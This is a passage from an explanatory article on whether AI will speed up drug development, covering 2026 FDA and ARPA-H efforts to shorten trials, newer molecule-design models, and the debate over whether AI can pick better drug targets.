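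Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, because insitro uses AI to look for the causes of disease. She doesn't think scientists need to understand all of biology first, and she expects AI to transform medicine eventually. Shaywitz adds that a pattern in human data could predict which drugs will work even if nobody can explain the pattern. If so, AI might partly compensate for the gap in understanding.

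### What the FDA is changing

Some of the delay in drug development comes from rules and habits that people can change, and US agencies started several efforts to change them in 2026. If these efforts work, they will speed up development of conventional drugs as well as AI-designed ones.

In September the FDA (2026) opened a pilot programme to shorten the time from identifying a drug to its first human trial. Companies work with research institutions that help prepare the application, and the agency reviews each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the whole application. Wicks (2026), in *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, points out that the FDA already has only 30 days to review an application to start human trials, so most of any time saved has to come from the preparation. The first applications under the pilot are due in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast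 on expedited IND pilot* (2026).

The FDA has also clarified how much manufacturing data companies need before Phase 1, since some had been submitting more than necessary. The agency estimates that this can save six to 12 months. For later stages, revised draft guidance explains when one strong pivotal trial with supporting evidence may be enough for approval. Avoiding a second Phase 3 trial could save more money than any of the early-stage measures.

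Another project addresses the idle time between trial phases. In April the FDA announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen had begun cancer trials that report results to the agency as they come in. The FDA had already received and checked data from AstraZeneca's trial, so the technology works, but nobody has shown that it shortens development. When the agency proposed a pilot of AI in early-phase trials, companies and academics asked it to set specific goals and ways to measure them, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

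The most ambitious plan is SURPASS, a programme run by ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds experimental health research. It will support teams for five years as they test drugs in trials without separate phases, with fewer patients and continuous data analysis. In *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026), the programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, said there was no reason not to aim to cut the cost of clinical development tenfold and the time by at least half. The programme had only just begun, and she said the savings were hard to quantify.

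### Would the models of 2026 do better?

The best argument against the sceptics is that the drugs with Phase 2 results came from software much weaker than the models of 2026. Dubach (2026), in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, reports that Isomorphic Labs' newer system scored twice as well as AlphaFold 3 on hard tests and beat the best physics-based methods, the kind that produced zasocitinib. Drug Target Review (2026) describes papers from early 2026 in which AI-designed molecules, including a short protein fragment that kills bacteria, worked in laboratory experiments.

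These results are good evidence that AI will keep getting better at making molecules, which Koller and Bender's group already accept. Evidence that it will get better at choosing targets is harder to find. In May, Google DeepMind published a study in *Nature* of Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that can propose new targets and new uses for existing drugs. This work is closer to the problem Koller describes, but trials still have to show that acting on a proposed target helps patients.

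Brendan Frey, co-founder of the AI company Deep Genomics, argues that AI's real promise is in decoding biology. In *Why AI for drug discovery will far exceed current expectations* (2025), he wrote that counting the AI drugs in trials "misses the point". He is right that the count is a poor measure of what newer models can do. Scannell responds that better models may not be enough, because a lack of data limits progress in many areas of biology and new data are slow to collect.

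Researchers could start to settle this without waiting for a new generation of drugs to reach Phase 2, because hundreds of conventional drugs are already there. They could publish the strongest models' predictions of which of these drugs will succeed. If those predictions proved clearly more accurate than those of experts or a simple rule based on genetics, that would be the first good evidence that AI can improve the stage where most of the value lies.
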